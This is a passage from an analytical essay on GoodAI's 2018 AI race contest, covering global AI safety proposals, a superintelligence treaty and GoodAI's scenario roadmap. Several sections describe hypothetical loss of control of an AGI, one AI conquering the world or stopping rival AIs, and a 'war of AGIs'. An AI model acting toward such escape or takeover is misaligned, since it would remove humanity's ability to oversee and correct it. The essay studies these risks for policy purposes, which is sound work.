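- it might become a guild that shuts out qualified researchers;
- it might make it look as if more was being done about safety than really was, which would discourage safety research;
- it might create the wrong incentives and make AGI less safe;
- it might take money and effort away from technical safety work.

He still expected an SRO to do more good than harm if its managers ran it well and kept it focused on safety. But he admitted that some of the penalties might need states to enforce them, which would be awkward because their armed forces might be in the race too. An SRO might therefore fail to prevent a race unless it worked with an intergovernmental organisation such as the United Nations. He thought it could still be useful for companies and universities, because it could act faster than governments and with fewer political complications.

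### Making every AI safe

Even a perfect agreement between Worley's two companies would not cover a third. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* focuses on this gap. Most safety proposals are "local", meaning they make one particular AI safe, for example by giving it good goals or confining it. A global solution makes every AI on Earth safe. A local solution can become global if an international agreement spreads it, or if the first AI to use it becomes the only power in the world.

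They sorted the global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many superintelligent AIs there would be:

| Group | How it would work | Main merit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | States ban AI, restrict something it needs, such as chips, or destroy the means of building it | Without advanced AI there can be no AI catastrophe | Enforcement would take something close to a world government |
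| One AI | The first superintelligent AI stops anyone from building another | Making one AI safe would make the whole world safe | Using it against another country's AI could be an act of war |
| A net of AIs | Many AIs watch one another and together stop any that becomes dangerous | The net is more intelligent than any single rogue, and one AI with badly chosen goals need not decide the future | The net could collapse into war or a dictatorship by one AI |
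| Humans inside AI | People become part of the AI, for example through brain implants or computer copies of their minds | An AI built around a person has no separate goals to align | The technology is far off, and a stronger AI with no need of humans could emerge inside the system |

The second group could make a race much worse. Turchin and Denkenberger warned that if one country was deliberately creating an AI that would start a war as soon as it existed, others might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Even the intention to build such an AI could attract the attention of secret services. A milder version is the "AI Nanny" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a limited AI that would watch over the planet while people worked out how to build something better. But creating it would probably require a world government, and critics had pointed out that making it safe would mean solving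 nearly all the same safety problems.

The third group conflicts with the Oxford model. A net needs many AIs at a similar level, so that none can overpower the rest, and more competing teams make this more likely. But more teams also mean less safety, as Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledged. They estimated that there were very roughly 100 teams, with about ten large companies doing most of the research, and concluded that adding more might be unnecessary. This doesn't address the risk that one AI releases something lethal, such as an engineered virus, before the others can react.

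They also listed 14 ways to influence a race, from reducing enmity to changing the total funding. They observed that a single actor can speed up AI development, but slowing it down takes global cooperation, so speeding up is more likely. They also observed that a race becomes more dangerous if everyone believes the winner takes everything.

They recommended very little. They rejected the "no AI" group as "immoral and ineffective", although they had earlier counted a world with an enforced ban among the acceptable outcomes. They thought the world was not united enough to create an AI Nanny and that nobody could copy a human mind. The most likely route to a mild superintelligence, in their view, was gradual progress at several large companies, with Google far ahead. This forecast of how the race might go gives the racers no reason to be careful.

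The journal version, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, tried to fill this gap. The third author, Brian Patrick Green, came from an applied ethics centre at Santa Clara University. A new section asked which local solutions could safely grow into global ones, and named five:

- Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", in which superintelligence consists of many narrow tools without goals of their own;
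- computer copies or models of human minds;
- organisations in which people and AI improve the work together;
- ready-made AI components with limited abilities and built-in safety measures;
- AI safety sold as a service, rather like antivirus software.

Turchin and colleagues asked a good question, because a laboratory that picks a safety method also picks, perhaps without noticing, a way for that method to spread. Their answers are less substantial. Three of the five appealed mainly because they could support an "AI police" to stop rogue systems, but the paper did not settle who would command it. It also noted that AI tools become more efficient when they can act on their own, so the system of harmless tools that Drexler proposed might turn into something dangerous.

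They still rejected "no AI", this time arguing that a ban would be unethical because people would lose the benefits of AI, and ineffective because the pressure to build it is so intense.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Worley had listed as a possible SRO, has since proposed a treaty that tests both reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions,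 and with stronger measures if those failed.

The moral objection is weaker against this treaty than against a complete ban, because people could keep using existing AI and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They would still lose whatever benefits more capable general AI would have brought in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues also have a better plan for existing chips. Turchin and Denkenberger had considered closing the world's 200 or so chip factories, but suspected that enough computers already existed to build AI. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, inspectors would track down existing chips as well as new ones. Tracking chips would not be enough, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and would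 need no approval. The treaty therefore also bans some AI research, though research is much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

The pressure to build AI remains the main obstacle. Turchin and Denkenberger thought a global ban might become possible only after a spectacular accident, such as an AI crashing 1,000 hacked aircraft into nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues hope leaders will act once they understand the risk of extinction, but concede the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

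## What GoodAI did with the results

After awarding the prizes in July 2018, GoodAI promised to keep working on the AI race. It began by inviting the winners to Prague.

### The winners in Prague

The Human-Level AI Conference of August 2018 combined three established conferences and drew more than 500 people. GoodAI was the local host and organised a panel for the contest's finalists, "AI Race and Societal Impacts", according to its web page *HLAI Conference*. Five prize winners came, including Turchin and Worley. Rosa (2018) called the panel one of his highlights in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*.

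Ó hÉigeartaigh and two of the judges, Yampolskiy and Dignum, joined the winners on the panel. It also included the kinds of people missing from GoodAI's jury. Alison Lowndes came from the chip maker NVIDIA, Irakli Beridze from UNICRI, a United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, and Hava Siegelmann from DARPA, the research agency of the US military. The winners could have asked them which proposals a company or a government would accept. Worley noted in *HLAI 2018 Talks* that nobody recorded the whole panel, so it is unclear whether anyone did.

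The fullest published account, Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?*, covers only one audience question. If a scientist works out how to build an AGI but finds that it is evil or useful only for harm, should the scientist publish? Siegelmann said yes, because others might find good uses for it. The questioner then ruled out good uses. Beridze and Ó hÉigeartaigh said no. Turchin compared the system to a grenade, which a trained soldier might be trusted with, but not a small child. Tak Lo, an investor at Zeroth.ai, offered to buy the AGI, probably as a joke.

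The question is relevant to a race because keeping a discovery secret protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery, which may not take long if the race is close. Turchin's answer also leaves open who would choose the soldier, and rival governments would be unlikely to agree on one.

After the conference, Worley took up the same problem in *HLAI 2018 Field Report*. He proposed a "sink" for dangerous research, a trusted team to which researchers could bring ideas they were afraid to publish. He had met researchers at the conference who felt alone with such worries. The sink would complement the safety helpline from GoodAI's first workshop, which was meant to share safety research. When a reader asked what would happen after a researcher got in touch, Worley replied that he wasn't sure, but that the team might advise leaving out some details or keeping the whole idea secret.

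The panel is the outcome most directly tied to the contest, since GoodAI created it partly for the finalists. It is hard to tell what the panel did for their proposals, because the published answers don't address any of them.

### One paper in a special issue

Yampolskiy's invitation to the entrants produced one clear result, an expanded version of Turchin and Denkenberger's classification that they wrote with Green. Yampolskiy edited the special issue of *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the safe development of new technologies. The book edition, *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy and Duettmann, 2020), contains ten papers, and the expanded classification is the only one that grew out of a prize entry. Schmidt's paper, the possible entry formatted for the same journal, is not in the book.

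Rosa documented the invitation in the announcement, so the link to the contest is fairly strong. But Turchin had already published in several academic journals and might well have published the paper without GoodAI's help. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who had taken part in the Tokyo workshop, also contributed a paper, on how to keep the peace in a society of AIs. The contest and its preparations may therefore have brought in two authors, though the only evidence in Yamakawa's case is that he attended the workshop.

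### Three futures for an imaginary company

GoodAI's main publication on the race after the contest was a large diagram with an explanatory article, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, dated 28 September 2018. It again follows the imaginary company C1, this time through three scenarios. GoodAI included some extreme cases to provoke discussion.

In the first scenario, C1 builds an AGI while its rivals are still trying to. It becomes anxious, deploys the system before making sure that it is safe, and loses control of it. In the second, developers see AGI mainly as a source of economic power. They keep most research private and form alliances largely for show, but they do a lot of safety work. In the third, AGI emerges gradually from narrow AI, meaning systems that each handle a limited kind of task, so society has time to adapt. The scenarios then branch:

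| Scenario | What happens next | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed AGI | It improves itself too fast for its developers | Doomsday, or a world where some people merge with the AGI and benefit while others don't |
| Rushed AGI | It improves slowly enough for people to react | The groups it harms push for a safety consortium, which includes C1 and regains control |
| Race with attention to safety | Developers work together | An international body builds a powerful and safe AGI |
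| Race with attention to safety | Developers work in secret, and several AGIs appear at about the same time | A "war of AGIs", or a stable balance like the one after the Second World War |
| Race with attention to safety | Developers work in secret, and C1 alone has an AGI | C1 conquers the world, shares the benefits, keeps them, or leaves Earth to explore the universe |
| Gradual transition | A consortium for narrow AI safety builds trust, and governments increase support for people who lose their jobs | The result depends on the motives of whoever builds the AGI |

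The Oxford model ends when the winner's AI either works or causes a disaster, and the roadmap continues from there. GoodAI also asked what the owner of a working AGI would do with it. Several of the roadmap's bad outcomes, such as conquest and extreme inequality, require no technical failure. GoodAI thus gave proper attention to the contest's second pitfall, that a select few might keep the benefits.

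GoodAI's answer to that pitfall is weak, though. Even a safe AGI would take over most jobs, and governments might be unable to raise enough tax to support everyone. GoodAI suggested that people could instead claim a share of the new wealth through an alliance of developers. But if governments lacked the power to tax the alliance, they probably could not make it pay out those shares either.

The roadmap gives no probabilities, so readers can't use it to judge which branch deserves the most effort. GoodAI thought the gradual route, which may look safest, could leave out the companies it would most need, because those working only on AGI might not join a consortium for narrow AI.

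### "United AI" and the reason to join

GoodAI concluded that collaboration was one of the keys to avoiding doomsday or a war of AGIs. Its example was "United AI", a worldwide organisation named after the United Nations, whose members would develop algorithms and safety measures together. It could start with a few companies cooperating on safety questions where little was at stake, and then grow. GoodAI argued that all the world's available talent could then contribute to safety and testing.

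That is a reason to want United AI, but the roadmap is not evidence that it would work, since GoodAI chose to draw collaboration as leading to a good outcome. In the Oxford model, a full merger would remove the race, but a partial one could make it worse. If members shared their algorithms and then fell out, they would be closely matched and know it, and under those conditions the model's teams drop nearly all precautions.

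Companies would also need a reason to join and stay. GoodAI conceded that finding the right incentives at each stage "remains one of the biggest challenges". In the rushed scenario, companies have an obvious incentive, but only after C1 has lost control. In the second scenario, GoodAI relied on various actors calling for collaboration, which they can do without giving anything up.

The article could have used Aldana's prize entry to show how hard this is. In his matrix, a player with a cooperative rival does better by cooperating only if it expects its own solo project to do more harm than good. The developers in the second scenario have worked hard on safety, so each has reason to expect its own project to do more good than harm. Better safety work therefore weakens their reason to join United AI. Penalties could change this calculation, and Worley had proposed some, but the article doesn't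 discuss the reasoning in either entry.

GoodAI mentioned the entries only near the end of its article, and only in general terms, saying they included self-regulation, international coordination and risk management frameworks. It linked to the six winners and invited readers to build on their ideas. The article's ten references include Armstrong and colleagues but none of the entries. Company C1, the branching decisions and the traffic-light colours come from GoodAI's earlier roadmap, and the advice to begin cooperating where little is at stake comes from the 2017 workshop in Prague. A version of the diagram was also labelled July 2018, the month of the results.

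The entries therefore had little visible influence on the roadmap. GoodAI's staff had read all 59 by then and may have picked up ideas without crediting them, but everything in the three scenarios can be explained without the contest.

### The Foresight meeting

The contest did reach the Foresight Institute's 2018 strategy meeting on AGI, whose roughly 50 participants included staff of the leading AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. Afanasjeva took part remotely and wrote the resulting report, *Artificial General Intelligence*, with Duettmann and eight others. *Artificial General Intelligence* lists the contest among recent projects on AI policy and recommends both roadmaps and prizes as ways to understand a race. It says the contest was not a complete solution but was "a valuable contribution to understanding sub-issues, such as the AI weapons race".

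This is weak evidence of the contest's value, since Afanasjeva ran the contest and Yampolskiy, another of the ten authors, judged it. The passage also doesn't name any entry, and its weapons example is odd because none of the three prize entries with known contents is mainly about weapons.

The report is more useful for its objections to the kind of solution GoodAI favoured. Duettmann and colleagues repeated a warning from the previous year's meeting that a global council on AI safety could share a weakness of the United Nations. Without an efficient way to make decisions and enough incentive to obey them, the council's resolutions would have no force. That warning applies directly to United AI. Duettmann and colleagues also thought that ordinary economic incentives might be too small compared with the advantages of AGI, which is a problem for any scheme of fines like Worley's.

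They gave three reasons why an AGI race might be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race:

- launching a nuclear attack is rarely attractive in itself, whereas AI promises profits;
- only governments could afford nuclear weapons, whereas AI was getting cheaper and many developers shared their models openly;
- satellites can spot large nuclear sites, whereas dangerous AI work may look just like harmless civilian work.

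The second reason has aged badly, at least for the front-runners, whose huge spending on data centres also gives inspectors something to look for.

### The round that never came

Rosa wrote in July 2018 that the next round would probably focus on concrete, measurable targets ("KPIs") and test how robust the solutions were. This was a sensible response to the judges' verdict that no entry was complete. GoodAI could have tested robustness by checking each proposal against both sides of each pair of assumptions from the Tokyo workshop.

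There is no sign that the round took place. *General AI Challenge*, GoodAI's later summary of the series, describes two rounds with a total of 698 registrations and 72 submissions. The 13 programs from the first round and the 59 entries from the second account for all 72 submissions. The programming round was also due to continue in 2018, but the total includes no further submissions from it.

The documented prizes for the two rounds total $22,000, less than 0.5% of the announced $5 million. This is partly because the first round had no winner and GoodAI meant the fund to last for years. Even so, the essay round paid out all the prize money it offered, and $5 million could have funded more than 300 rounds of that size.

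GoodAI continued to fund outside research. The timeline on its *About* page lists a grants programme that began in August 2020 with $300,000 pledged, nearly 14 times the documented prize money. The grants were for projects related to its own fundamental research. The timeline runs to February 2024 and lists no later contest and no later project on the AI race. GoodAI mentions the Challenge and the AI Roadmap Institute only as things it did "in the past", without saying when or why they ended.

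The Institute had never been devoted only to safety. GoodAI's *Events* lists a Berlin talk on how to get to general AI fast, held less than three weeks before the Prague workshop on avoiding a race. The list ends with that workshop and omits the one in Tokyo, so it doesn't show when the Institute ended. GoodAI's *Proposals* includes the September 2018 roadmap among the Institute's publications, so the Institute was at least nominally active until then.

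### Games and drones

GoodAI still aims to build general AI. It says it is developing agents that gradually gain skills and recursively improve themselves, the kind of AI that the Tokyo participants linked to a winner-takes-all race. Its actual projects are more modest, and include *AI People*, a game whose characters are agents built on large language models, and long-term memory for such agents.

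Rosa now divides his time between games and autonomous agents, including drones. His 3 September 2026 post in *Marek's Dev Diary* (Rosa, 2026) is entirely about *Space Engineers 2*. The only AI described in the post controls the game's characters, which can now warn their allies and retreat when hurt.

In *Prometheus* (2025), GoodAI announced that it was turning an internal project into a separate venture, GoodAI Swarm Robotics. The venture's drones are meant to fly indoors without a pilot, GPS or a radio signal, and to work out how to reach the goals people give them. By June 2026 a second prototype was ready, and the company was looking for fire brigades, builders and industrial firms to test it. GoodAI wants the venture to lead Europe in drone swarms and lists defence logistics among the uses.

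When it presented the prototype, GoodAI (2026) wrote that "this technology will exist, and the question is who builds it and where", and that it would rather build it itself, in Europe. An AGI developer could justify racing with the same argument, that if someone is going to build the technology anyway, holding back only lets a rival build it. In the Oxford model, a preference for winning oneself counts as enmity, which leads teams to cut corners. In 2017, GoodAI had helped to write that coming second needed to be okay. However, a search-and-rescue drone is far from AGI, and wanting a European supplier doesn't mean neglecting safety.
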